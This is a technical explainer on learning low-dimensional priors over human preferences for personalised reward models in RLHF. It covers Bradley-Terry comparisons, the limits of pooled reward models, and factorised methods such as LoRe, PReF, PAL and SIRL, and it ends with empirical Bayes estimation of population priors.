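# Learning a low-dimensional prior over human preferences for fast adaptation in reinforcement learning

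## Why one reward function is not enough, and what a prior over preferences is

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores a computer system's actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) to raise the score. For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward function, so engineers learn one from people's judgements. This technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is now the usual way to shape the behaviour of chatbots.

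Standard methods for learning from human preferences produce one reward function for everybody. Learning a low-dimensional prior instead uses many people's judgements to find the few ways in which their preferences differ, and how those differences are distributed across the population. A few answers from a new person are then enough to estimate their reward function.

### From comparisons to behaviour

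The modern form of the technique goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Its motivating examples were a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, tasks that people can judge by watching but would struggle to capture in a formula. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to score behaviour in a way that predicted their choices, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trained the policy to earn high scores. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

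Each such judgement, that one of two behaviours or responses is better than the other, is a comparison. The people who supply the comparisons for training are evaluators, and the network that learns to score behaviour is the reward model. What connects the scores to the comparisons is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

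Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which shrinks as the winner's score increases relative to the loser's.

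The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change its predictions. It also treats how often a response wins as a measure of how strongly it is preferred. If response a wins 73% of the time, the fitted gap is one point, whether one person wavers between the two responses or 73% of people firmly prefer a.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same sequence to GPT-3. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking yielded a set of pairwise comparisons. One reward model learned from all of them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO then trained the language model to score well under that reward model, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. The reward model received the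 prompt and the response but not the identity of the contractor who had made the choice, so it was a pooled reward model, one that learns from everyone's comparisons without telling evaluators apart. The paper acknowledges that this procedure aligns the model with the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

### What pooling loses

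Suppose that 51% of people prefer the first of two answers to a subjective question and 49% prefer the second. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show the limits of a model that pools everyone's preferences. A system that cannot tell people apart can always give the majority answer, which fails the same 49% of people every time. Or it can choose between the answers in proportion to the votes, which gives everyone the answer they don't prefer about half the time. The second policy satisfies people slightly less often on average, 50.02% of the time against 51%.

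A pooled reward model cannot distinguish a divided public from an indifferent one. A 51 to 49 split produces a score gap of 0.04 points, the same gap the formula would give if every person were almost indifferent. The two situations call for opposite responses, because indifferent people lose almost nothing whichever answer they get. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, goes further and claims that an aggregated reward model cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split. Taken literally, that is too strong, because full agreement pushes the predicted probability towards 100% while an even split leaves it at 50%.

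Pooling people's preferences also loses information about how much each person cares. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Pooled training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little and hurts poorer students a lot. As an invented example, suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users who are well off and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is +1.2, so a designer maximising total benefit would include it, but users would reject it in four comparisons out of five.

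Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds in general. With unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each response by its average probability of beating the others. Borda count reflects how often a response wins but not how much anyone cares. They conclude that evaluators have an incentive to misreport their preferences to pull the shared model their way. Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response, which can show where people disagree but not what score any particular person would give.

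How much could a system gain by knowing whom it is serving? Barreto and colleagues answer with a small game. A player must choose between responses a and b for a person H drawn at random from the population, and p(H) is the probability that this person prefers a. If the player chooses before learning who the person is, the best move is whichever response wins on average. If the player chooses afterwards, the best move is whichever response that person favours. The expected success rates obey

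E[max(p(H), 1 − p(H))] ≥ max(E[p(H)], 1 − E[p(H)])

with the informed player on the left. In the 51 to 49 case, if everybody's mind is firmly made up, the left side is 100% and the right side 51%. If instead each person is individually a 51 to 49 coin toss, both sides equal 51% and knowing the person is worthless. In general the two sides are equal whenever everyone leans the same way, however weakly. So the possible gain comes entirely from disagreement between people, and none of it from the noise in each person's own choices. The left side is also a ceiling: it assumes that the player knows p(H) exactly, whereas a real system has to guess it from a few answers.

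Whether the gain is worth having depends on how much people disagree, and the evidence is mixed. The contractors who trained the GPT-3 reward model agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%, so the pooled models carried over fairly well to unfamiliar people. But the company had hired these contractors for their performance on a screening test and given them detailed written instructions, which presumably removed some of the variety in taste that ordinary users would show. We also can't tell from the agreement rate how much of the disagreement came from taste and how much from carelessness.

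Pooling fails when people's preferences conflict. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) built a dataset with two simulated users, one who cared about helpfulness and one who cared about honesty, and removed the pairs on which they agreed. A pooled model correctly predicted 49.8% of the choices, no better than chance, though the filtering almost guarantees this result. Their maze experiment is stronger evidence. Simulated users wanted a robot to go to different goals, and the policy trained on the pooled reward, which averaged their preferences, settled on a wrong goal that satisfied none of them.

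### Preference parameters, prior and posterior

The obvious alternative, a separate reward model for each person, asks too much of people, since a reward model typically needs thousands of comparisons. The way out is to let most of the model be common property and give each person only a few numbers of their own. These numbers are the person's preference parameters. In the simplest design, the shared part of the model consists of reward features, learned functions that each score a response on one criterion, and a person's reward is a weighted sum of them:

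r_h(a) = w_1·φ_1(a) + w_2·φ_2(a) + … + w_d·φ_d(a)

The features φ are the same for everybody, while the weights w belong to person h. Take two features, detail and warmth, and two responses: a scores 2 on detail and 0 on warmth, b scores 0 and 1. Someone with weights (1, 0) gives a a lead of two points and will choose it 88% of the time. Someone with weights (−1, 1) puts it three points behind and will choose it 5% of the time. Two numbers per person account for opposite choices. (The features have no such tidy names in practice, because they come out of training and nobody writes them by hand.)

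What the system assumes about a new person's parameters before that person has answered anything is the prior. What it holds after some answers is the posterior, and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

p(w | answers) ∝ p(answers | w) · p(w)

The first factor on the right is the Bradley-Terry probability of the answers if the weights were w, and the second is the prior. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses the same rule to define a cold start, which is when a system has no answers from a user. The posterior then equals the prior, so everything the system does for that person depends on the prior. Adaptation is the step that follows, and it includes both estimating the new person's preference parameters and changing the system's behaviour to match.

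### Two meanings of "low-dimensional prior"

The phrase covers two different things, and papers that use similar language often supply only one of them.

The prior can have two parts. The first restricts the system to reward functions that some setting of a few parameters can produce. In the example above, this rules out anyone who cares about humour. The second is a probability distribution over the remaining reward functions. It might express that most people want detail, or that people who dislike detail tend to want warmth. The restriction alone specifies how people can differ, but not which preferences a new person is likely to have. Adding the distribution lets the system make a sensible first guess and use an answer about detail to update its estimate of warmth too.

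Many papers learn only the restriction. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a set of basis reward functions from many users and then fits a new user's weights to that user's comparisons, requiring only that the weights be non-negative and sum to one. Barreto and colleagues likewise learn features and then fit the weights with no distribution over people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty on large weights. This penalty is mathematically equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero and equally wide in every direction, so it does imply a distribution, but one that contains no information about people. The same is true of *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which starts every person from a fixed distribution that gives each reward dimension equal expected weight.

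Conversely, *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) takes the features as known and learns the distribution, updating it after each simulated user's session so that the next user's session starts from a better guess. Poddar and colleagues use a distribution during training. They train an encoder, a network that maps a person's comparisons to an estimate of their parameters, and penalize estimates that are far from the prior.

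*Undertone* (2026) uses both meanings of a prior in one formula. It predicts how much a person will like an image from 391 numbers that describe the image, and it learns from ratings instead of comparisons. Ten ratings are too few to determine 391 weights, so the method first fits weights for each of 219 other raters and uses their mean and covariance (a table of how the weights vary together) as the prior. With no ratings from a new person, it predicts what the average rater would give. As ratings arrive, the estimate moves almost only in directions in which the other raters differed from each other, and 219 raters can differ in at most 218 directions. The mean and covariance define the distribution, and the near-zero variance in all other directions acts as a restriction.

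### Known evaluators and new people

A personalised reward model can be used to predict further choices by people whose comparisons it trained on, or choices by people absent from the training data. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Barreto and colleagues call them intra-user and inter-user generalisation, while Bose and colleagues refer to seen and unseen users. Only the second task is adaptation to a new person. To test it, researchers must hold out whole people, then split each held-out person's comparisons into some the system may learn from and others used for testing.

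A preference model can be much less accurate for new users than for users it saw in training. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) examined pairs of images on which two users had opposite preferences, so a model that knew nothing about the person could do no better than 50%. Its predictor was right 61.44% of the time for users seen in training and 55.23% for new users, which cut its advantage over guessing by more than half. A reported accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of user it was measured on. According to Barreto and colleagues, for example, the published tests of Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning covered only known users, even though the method could in principle serve new ones.

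### Two phases and the assumption behind them

All of these methods have two phases. The first happens once and takes a lot of data and computation. Developers gather comparisons from many evaluators, label each comparison with its evaluator (an anonymous code will do), and train the shared part of the model together with every evaluator's own parameters. The second phase happens for each new person and takes far less of both. The person answers some questions, and the system estimates only their few parameters while the shared part stays frozen. The most common design is the factorised reward model, which splits the reward into shared features and personal weights. In the main comparisons by Barreto and colleagues, the shared part was a language model with two billion parameters and the personal part was 32 weights. Meta-learning, which trains a model across many tasks so that it picks up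 a new one quickly, follows a similar pattern but does not necessarily limit the personal part to a few numbers.

Barreto and colleagues note that simpler adaptation tends to require more demanding training. That tradeoff suits a company with large computers and users who want fast results, but it doesn't suit everyone. Their analysis also shows that when people have the same preferences, a model that distinguishes between them gains nothing and may need more data to reach the accuracy of one that doesn't.

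The scheme also assumes that people differ in only a few ways, and that these ways are the same for the evaluators as for everyone else. Shenfeld and colleagues state this as a premise of their method. The assumption can fail in at least two ways. First, a new person may care about something on which the evaluators never differed. The features may then not represent it, and if they don't, no number of answers in the second phase will recover it. Second, people's tastes may have no common structure at all. Puech and colleagues tested this case by shuffling the labels of the teaching styles separately for each simulated student, so that one student's liking for worked examples carried no information about another's and the prior had no shared structure to learn.

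## Learning shared reward features from many evaluators

The first phase of training jointly learns the reward features that all evaluators share and the weights specific to each evaluator. Its only data are comparisons, each labeled with an identifier for the evaluator who made it.

Write x for a prompt, y for a response and i for an evaluator. The weighted sum of features is then

r_i(x, y) = w_i · φ(x, y)

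where φ(x, y) is the list of d feature scores for the response, w_i is the evaluator's list of d weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that evaluator i prefers y to another response y′:

P(y preferred to y′ by i) = σ(w_i · Δ), where Δ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)

The training loss has the same form as for a pooled model. If y won, the comparison adds −log σ(w_i · Δ) to the loss. Training minimizes the total over the evaluators' weights as well as the features. The pooled model is the special case with one feature and a weight of 1 for every evaluator.

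Suppose the two features are length and formality. Evaluator A has weights (2, 0) and likes longer answers. B has weights (−2, 0) and likes shorter ones. C has weights (0, 2), likes formal answers and doesn't care about length. The table gives each evaluator's score gap on three pairs of responses, followed by the probability that the evaluator chooses the first response.

| Evaluator | First response longer by 1 | First response more formal by 1 | First response longer and more formal by 1 |
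|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 0) | 2 → 0.88 | 0 → 0.50 | 2 → 0.88 |
| B (−2, 0) | −2 → 0.12 | 0 → 0.50 | −2 → 0.12 |
| C (0, 2) | 0 → 0.50 | 2 → 0.88 | 2 → 0.88 |

On pairs that differ only in length, the longer response wins half of A's and B's combined comparisons, so a model that pools them predicts a 0.5 probability that either person prefers the longer response. Adding C's comparisons doesn't change this prediction, because C chooses at random on such pairs. The pooled model therefore predicts 0.5 for all three people, which is correct only for C.

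### The evaluator-by-comparison matrix

The table is a small version of a matrix with one row per evaluator and one column per pair of responses. Stack the evaluators' weights into a matrix W and the feature differences into a matrix Φ, and a single product gives every score gap:

S = WΦ, P = σ(S)

The sigmoid acts on each cell separately, and each answer is a 1 or a 0 drawn with the probability in its cell. S has rank at most d however many evaluators and pairs there are, so d rows are enough to build all the others by scaling and adding. In the example, B's row of score gaps is A's row with the signs reversed, and the third column is the sum of the first two.

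These regularities let the model predict missing judgments. Suppose B never judged the third pair. In A's and C's rows, the third column is the sum of the first two, so B's missing score gap must be −2 + 0 = −2, and B will choose the first response with probability 0.12. Real training data contain only the choices, not the score gaps, so the model needs many answers to learn such a rule. The sigmoid adds another difficulty, because applying a nonlinear function to each entry of a low-rank matrix generally raises its rank.

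Bose and colleagues trace the idea to collaborative ranking, a branch of research on recommender systems that uses everyone's comparisons to complete each user's ranking. The classic method learns a separate column of numbers for every item, which works for a film catalogue but not for text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^9,226 different texts of 2,048 tokens. A neural network therefore has to compute the column from the text, which also lets the model score responses nobody has judged.

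The network can be small. In their experiments, Bose and colleagues used an existing reward model, left unchanged, to turn each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and learned one matrix to turn those into feature scores. With ten features and 1,000 evaluators, training fits only about 51,000 parameters, including each evaluator's weights. Barreto and colleagues instead trained an entire language model, replacing its final layer with one output per feature.

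Barreto and colleagues tested whether a model needs to tell evaluators apart while it learns the features, or whether a developer can train a pooled reward model, freeze its internal features and fit personal weights afterwards. They simulated people who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length, its share of adverbs and its use of alliteration. After ten answers from each of 500 new people, the factorised model with 32 features predicted about 70% of their other choices. Fitting personal weights to the pooled model's frozen features did no better than using the pooled model without adaptation.

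Their explanation is that features learned without evaluator labels don't capture how people differ. In the example above, length doesn't help predict the combined choices of A and B, so a pooled model could fail to represent it. But the test doesn't isolate this cause, because the refitted layer also had 1,024 weights per person while the factorised model had 32, and 1,024 weights are much harder to estimate from ten answers.

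### Why joint training is unstable

If the features are known, finding a person's weights is ordinary logistic regression. The loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point. If the features and weights are learned together, the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to reach it, because the score gap is a product of unknown features and unknown weights.

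A case with one evaluator, one feature and one comparison is enough to show that the loss is not convex in w and Δ together. The loss is then −log σ(wΔ), which is 0.31 both when w and Δ are 1 and when they are −1. Halfway between these two solutions, w and Δ are both 0 and the loss is 0.69, whereas a convex loss can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The slope with respect to each unknown is proportional to the other unknown, so both slopes are zero at the midpoint, and training that started exactly there would never move.

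Shenfeld and colleagues ran into these problems in practice. They describe many local minima, solutions in which the evaluators' weights carry no useful information, and results that depend heavily on the random starting point. Their method, PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), therefore starts from a rough solution:

1. Arrange the observed choices in the evaluator-by-comparison matrix, as 1s and 0s.
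2. Apply singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the low-rank matrix closest to a given one and splits it into two factors. One factor supplies starting weights for each evaluator, and the other supplies starting feature differences for each pair.
3. Train the neural network to reproduce those feature differences from the text.
4. Adjust the network and the weights together to maximise the likelihood of the choices, with a penalty on the squared size of the weights (an L2 penalty).

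The second step is crude because it ignores the sigmoid and treats each 1 or 0 as if it were the underlying probability. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that it still picks up the dominant patterns and that the fourth step can correct its errors. They added the penalty because either the features or the weights tended to become very large, which made the trained model worse.

To test the two additions, they trained each version of the method ten times on the same data with different random seeds. Starting from random weights instead of the singular value decomposition made the results vary much more from run to run, especially for new people. Removing the penalty also increased the variation. The main reason to use both additions is therefore that they make the results more reliable, which matters to a developer who can train a large model only once.

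The starting step needs several evaluators to judge the same pairs, and most preference datasets don't have this overlap. PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and about 1,500 people from 75 countries, has none, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate the participants' judgements, 50 for each pair. This filled only about 3% of the matrix of evaluators and pairs. Their other dataset, Attributes, has a complete matrix of 84 evaluators and 100 pairs, but a language model simulated all of those evaluators too. PReF's features therefore come largely from language models' predictions of what people would choose.

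They call the learning problem ill-posed without overlapping judgements. That may be too pessimistic, since Bose and colleagues trained their model on the original PRISM choices. When the features are computed from the text, the network can relate two pairs even if no evaluator judged both, as long as the texts are similar in relevant ways. The starting step can't do this because it treats each pair as a separate column.

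### Whether the features are human criteria

Barreto and colleagues write that each learned feature can be interpreted as a criterion people use, and each weight as how much a person values it. The mathematics does not support reading the features one at a time. Take any invertible d × d matrix R, multiply the features by R, and multiply the weights by the transpose of R's inverse. The two changes cancel:

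(R⁻ᵀw) · (Rφ) = w · φ

In the example, we can replace length and formality with two new features, length plus formality and length minus formality. A's weights change from (2, 0) to (1, 1), B's from (−2, 0) to (−1, −1), and C's from (0, 2) to (1, −1). When one of two equally formal responses is longer by 1, both new features differ by 1, so A's score gap is 1 + 1 = 2, B's is −2 and C's is 0, as before. C cares only about formality under the original features, but under the new ones C likes length plus formality and dislikes length minus formality. No number of comparisons can show which description is right, because both give the same score gaps for every pair of responses.

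Statisticians call this non-identifiability. The comparisons can determine the space of reward functions that the features span, but not the axes within it. Some relationships between people's weights don't depend on the axes. A's weights, for instance, are the exact opposite of B's under any R. The distance between two people's weights does depend on the axes. If we measure length in units a tenth as large, the length feature becomes ten times bigger and A's and B's weights shrink to (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0). A and B now look close together and C looks far from both, although nobody's preferences have changed. A developer who groups users by the distance between their weights could therefore get groups that depend on which axes training happened to produce.

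PReF's penalty on large weights narrows the choice of axes but doesn't fully determine it, because rotating the axes leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. In theory, the penalty doesn't fix the overall scale either. Halving every weight and doubling every feature keeps all the predictions the same and cuts the penalty to a quarter. Training could therefore keep shrinking the weights forever, though in practice it stops after 500 or 1,000 steps.

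Shenfeld and colleagues checked whether their features had recognisable meanings. In the Attributes dataset, GPT-4o played people with two traits each, drawn from seven opposed pairs such as verbose and concise, formal and informal, or humorous and serious. After training, the researchers computed the principal components of the features, which are the directions in which the responses vary most. For each component, they gave GPT-4 the responses at the two extremes and asked it how they differed. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to traits the researchers had put into the data.

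Principal components were a sensible choice because they stay the same when the features are rotated, though not when one feature is rescaled relative to another. But the result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had also instructed GPT-4o to write responses that displayed these traits. Length and formality would probably stand out in any reasonable representation of the texts, with or without the evaluators' choices. Labelling the components of a pooled reward model in the same way would have helped to separate the effect of the evaluators' choices from that of the texts. The simulated evaluators' tastes were also specified as pairs of adjectives, so the test can't show whether real people's preferences divide up so neatly.

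None of this affects the accuracy of predictions, but it matters when someone wants to show users a profile of their own preferences or let them edit it. Adding features with a fixed meaning partly solves the problem, and Barreto and colleagues suggest hand-made scores for safety, helpfulness or factuality. But a person's weight on factuality is still ambiguous if a combination of the learned features can reproduce the factuality score.

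### Three constraints on people's preferences

Barreto and colleagues say that PReF and LoRe (Bose and colleagues) have the same architecture as their own reward-feature model. The shared features do have the same architecture, but the methods allow different weights on them, so they differ in which people they can represent.

PReF and the reward-feature model let each weight be any positive or negative number, so a single feature can represent both people who like length and people who dislike it. Weights that are larger in magnitude represent more consistent choices. Someone with weights (4, 0) ranks responses exactly as A does but chooses the longer one with probability 0.98 instead of 0.88.

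LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so each person's reward is a weighted average of the same basis functions. If those functions are length and formality, no weighted average can represent B's dislike of long answers. LoRe comes closest by putting all of B's weight on formality, which predicts a probability of 0.5 on the length pair, where the true probability is 0.12.

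The model can fit opposed tastes only if the basis covers both directions. Suppose the basis functions are 2 × length, −2 × length and 2 × formality. A, B and C can each put all their weight on one of them, and someone who cares about neither criterion can split their weight equally between the first two. Training can discover such opposed functions because it learns the basis from the data, but the model needs more functions than one with free weights. It needs at least d + 1 to cover every direction in a d-dimensional space.

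Each person can be plotted as a point, with their taste for length on one axis and their taste for formality on the other. The three basis functions are the corners of a triangle, and LoRe can represent only the people inside it or on its edges. This excludes anyone who dislikes formality or likes length more than A does. In return, a handful of answers can't push a new person's estimate to an extreme that the basis functions don't allow. The constraint also leaves less freedom to change the axes, but some remains because any larger triangle that encloses the same evaluators fits their choices equally well.

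A different way to describe people comes from psychology. In the ideal-point model, which dates from 1950, each person has a favourite spot in some space and prefers whatever lies closer to it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, combine this with a limited number of prototypes. Each prototype p_k is an ideal point, and a person's own ideal point a_i is a blend of them, again with non-negative weights that sum to one:

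score_i(y) = ‖f(y) − f(a_i)‖², where a_i = w_i1·p_1 + … + w_iK·p_K

Here f is a learned mapping that everyone shares. The score is a squared distance, so lower is better.

An ideal point can express a taste for moderation. Someone whose ideal answer is 300 words long prefers 300 words to 200, and 200 to 600. A single weight on length can't produce both choices, since the first needs a positive weight and the second a negative one. But the difference from a factorised reward is smaller than it seems. With length y in hundreds of words, the negative squared distance is

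−(y − 3)² = −y² + 6y − 9

The constant drops out of every comparison, leaving a feature −y², whose weight is the same for everybody, and a feature y, whose weight is twice the person's ideal length. Chen and colleagues show more generally that when the mapping f is linear, the score difference between two responses is the sum of a part that all people share and a part that is linear in the person's blending weights. If f is a neural network, the score is no longer exactly linear in those weights.

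They acknowledge that the method can't represent a new person whose ideal point lies outside the region spanned by the prototypes. LoRe's triangle has the same limitation. In a second version of PAL, the prototypes depend on the prompt, and Bose and colleagues point out that this version is mathematically a special case of LoRe.

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a situation much like that of A and B, using summaries of Reddit posts with labels altered so that a majority of evaluators preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. With two prototypes, PAL predicted 92.8% of the choices of known evaluators and, after ten comparisons each, 91.6% of those of new people. The best competing method, which trains a language model directly on personal comparisons, reached 91.1% for known evaluators but only about 55% for new people. The gap for new people is less impressive because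 the competing method treats them all alike, and an ordinary model with no personalisation also scored 55%. The test shows that PAL can recognise which of two groups a person belongs to when the number of prototypes matches the number of groups.

PAL's results on image preferences show that a better score need not come from personalisation. On Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of people's choices between generated images, PAL could beat existing reward models even with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same preferences. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to annotators had removed most of the disagreement from datasets of this kind. They created disagreement by tinting images so that one group preferred red and another blue. On an equal mix of tinted and original pairs, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a model with one reward for everyone.

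Bose and colleagues ran a larger test of LoRe on PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten existing reward models score eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts. They simulated each user by drawing ten non-negative weights that sum to one and taking the weighted average of the ten scores. Each comparison paired the user's highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. There were 1,000 training users with 45 comparisons each, and 1,000 new users with nine each. The table shows prediction accuracy for the new users.

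| Diversity of users | Pooled model | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most diverse | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Moderately diverse | 87.2% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| Least diverse | 93.1% | 91.8% | 96.1% |

LoRe beats the pooled model by about seven percentage points when users differ most and three when they differ least, as we'd expect if the gain comes from disagreement among users. However, the experimental design heavily favours LoRe. The users were constructed as linear mixtures of reward functions, with non-negative weights that sum to one, so they satisfied LoRe's central assumption.

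The new users also closely resembled the training users. In the most diverse setting, nearly every user's weight fell on just one of the ten reward models. Each new user therefore had roughly 100 near-copies among the 1,000 training users, and the nine answers were needed only to identify which of the ten types the user was. The pooled model's 86.4% suggests that the comparisons were easy, too. The responses a user likes most and least out of eight will often be far apart by anyone's standards.

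PAL's failure to beat the pooled model is puzzling because PAL also represents people as blends. Bose and colleagues tuned the number of prototypes to the new data but kept PAL's other settings as published, which may have hurt it. But Shenfeld and colleagues gave each method the same number of tuning runs and also found PAL weak on their Attributes data. After ten answers from a new person, PAL scored 59% and PReF scored 83%. These comparisons can't show which constraint on people is best, because the methods differ in other ways. For instance, on top of the frozen reward model, LoRe learns a single matrix, while PAL trains a two-layer network.

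### Learning features from similarity judgements

A model trained on preference comparisons has to infer both what people pay attention to and what they want from the same answers. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by showing a person three robot movements and asking which two are most alike. The idea is that two movements will seem similar if they match on everything that matters, even when they look different, and dissimilar if they differ on any one thing that matters. For example, two quite different paths for carrying a mug might seem similar because both stay close to the table and far from a laptop.

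This approach avoids the main problem with pooling. A and B disagree about whether a long answer is better than a short one, but they would presumably agree that two long answers are alike. Researchers can therefore combine similarity judgements from people with opposite tastes without the judgements cancelling out.

Training places each movement at a point in feature space and measures the squared distance d between points. If a person picks P and Q as the similar pair and leaves out N, the judgement adds this to the loss:

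max(d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α, 0)

The loss falls to zero once N is further from P than Q is, by at least a margin α. A second term does the same with P and Q swapped, because neither is the natural reference point. After learning the features, the system learns each person's reward from ordinary comparisons. In SIRL that reward is another neural network on top of the features, so the method supplies shared features but doesn't represent each person with a few numbers.

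Bobu and colleagues first tested SIRL in two simulations, each with four true features hidden from the learning system. One was a small grid world. The other was a robot arm at a table, where the features were the height above the table, whether the hand was upright, and the distances to a laptop and to a person. They mainly compared SIRL with learning features from the preference comparisons of 10 or 50 simulated people, using the same total number of questions. With 1,000 questions, SIRL's features predicted the true ones better in both simulations, and rewards built on SIRL's features were more accurate. With only 100 questions on the robot arm, SIRL was no better than a network with random features.

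The alternative, training a network on preferences, did surprisingly badly. A random network was often a better starting point. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the trained network had learned features that happened to correlate with people's choices, and that wrong features are harder to recover from than none. The same problem could affect any method that learns features from comparisons. In the grid world, 50 simulated people gave worse features than 10. The total number of questions was fixed, so each of the 50 answered at most 20.

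The study with real people was much smaller. Ten participants from a university campus, aged 20 to 28 and mostly with a technical background, each made 100 similarity judgements about the robot arm and then 100 preference comparisons. SIRL's features predicted the true features twice as well as a random network's did. Rewards built on SIRL's features also predicted people's choices better, even when the researchers trained the features on nine participants and tested them on the tenth (p = 0.043). But the improvement was much smaller than in simulation, and the researchers did not test the preference-trained alternative with real people.

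The participants' preferences weren't really their own, either, because the researchers told them that the relevant features were the distances to the table and the laptop, and assigned each of them a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen, that implied what to prefer. Some participants found it hard to judge similarity when both distances changed at once. Predictions were slightly better for the six people whose scenario involved both features, which Bobu and colleagues read as a hint that the model had entangled the two. The loss doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on distances between movements in feature space, which stay the same when the feature axes rotate. Similarity judgements therefore limit how far one feature can stretch relative to another, but they don't determine which axis represents distance to the table and which represents distance to the laptop.

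## Probability distributions over people's preference parameters

To learn which preferences are common, and not just which are possible, developers usually start from a hierarchical model, which treats the evaluators' data as the result of two random draws:

1. Each person's weights come from a population distribution: w_i ~ N(μ, Σ).
2. Each of that person's answers then comes from the Bradley-Terry formula: P(y preferred to y′ by i) = σ(w_i · Δ).

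N(μ, Σ) is a Gaussian, or bell curve, in several dimensions. The mean μ lists the average weights, and the covariance Σ records how much each weight varies between people and which weights vary together. Suppose the weights on detail and warmth each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is −0.5. If a new person's weight on detail is one point above average, the best guess for their weight on warmth falls by half a point.

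### Estimating the distribution from evaluators

Empirical Bayes chooses the μ and Σ that make the evaluators' answers as probable as possible. Since nobody knows an evaluator's true weights, it averages over all the values they could have:

maximise ∏_i ∫ p(answers of i | w) · N(w; μ, Σ) dw

It would be simpler to estimate each evaluator's weights separately and take the mean and covariance of those estimates. But every estimate contains some error, and the errors add to the spread:

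variance of the estimates = variance between people + variance of the errors

Suppose the true weights on length have a variance of 1, and each evaluator has answered so few questions that the error variance is also 1. The estimated weights then have a variance of 2, so a developer who uses them as the prior will overestimate the variance between people by a factor of two. If a new person's answers alone suggest a weight 2 above average, with the same error variance, the correct estimate is 1 above average, but the developer's is 1.33. The system overreacts to a few answers, which a prior should prevent. The errors also weaken the estimated correlations between preferences. If the variances for detail and warmth both double from 1 to 2 while their covariance stays at −0.5, a one-point difference in detail changes the guess about warmth by only a quarter of a point instead of half a point.

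When the data are comparisons, some of these estimates don't exist. If an evaluator chose the longer response ten times out of ten, a larger weight on length always makes those choices more probable, so no finite weight fits best. Penalizing large weights solves this but can cause the opposite error, understating how much people differ. In the example, the best estimate for each person is halfway between the raw estimate and the average, and these estimates have a variance of only 0.5.

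Empirical Bayes avoids both errors by keeping track of the uncertainty in each estimate. A standard algorithm, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess for μ and Σ and computes each evaluator's posterior, with mean m_i and covariance V_i. It then updates the population distribution and repeats:

μ = average of m_i

Σ = average of [V_i + (m_i − μ)(m_i − μ)ᵀ]

In the example, the spread of the posterior means contributes 0.5 to the variance and the remaining uncertainty about each person contributes the other 0.5, giving the true value of 1. *Undertone*, the image-rating method, fits each rater first. This is simpler, but it distorts the prior by an amount that depends on how precisely the ratings determine each rater's weights.

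Empirical Bayes treats the fitted μ and Σ as exact. A fully hierarchical Bayesian model puts a distribution over them as well, which matters most when there are few evaluators. With 32 features, Σ has 528 distinct entries, far too many to estimate precisely from forty evaluators.

### Origins in marketing and decision analysis

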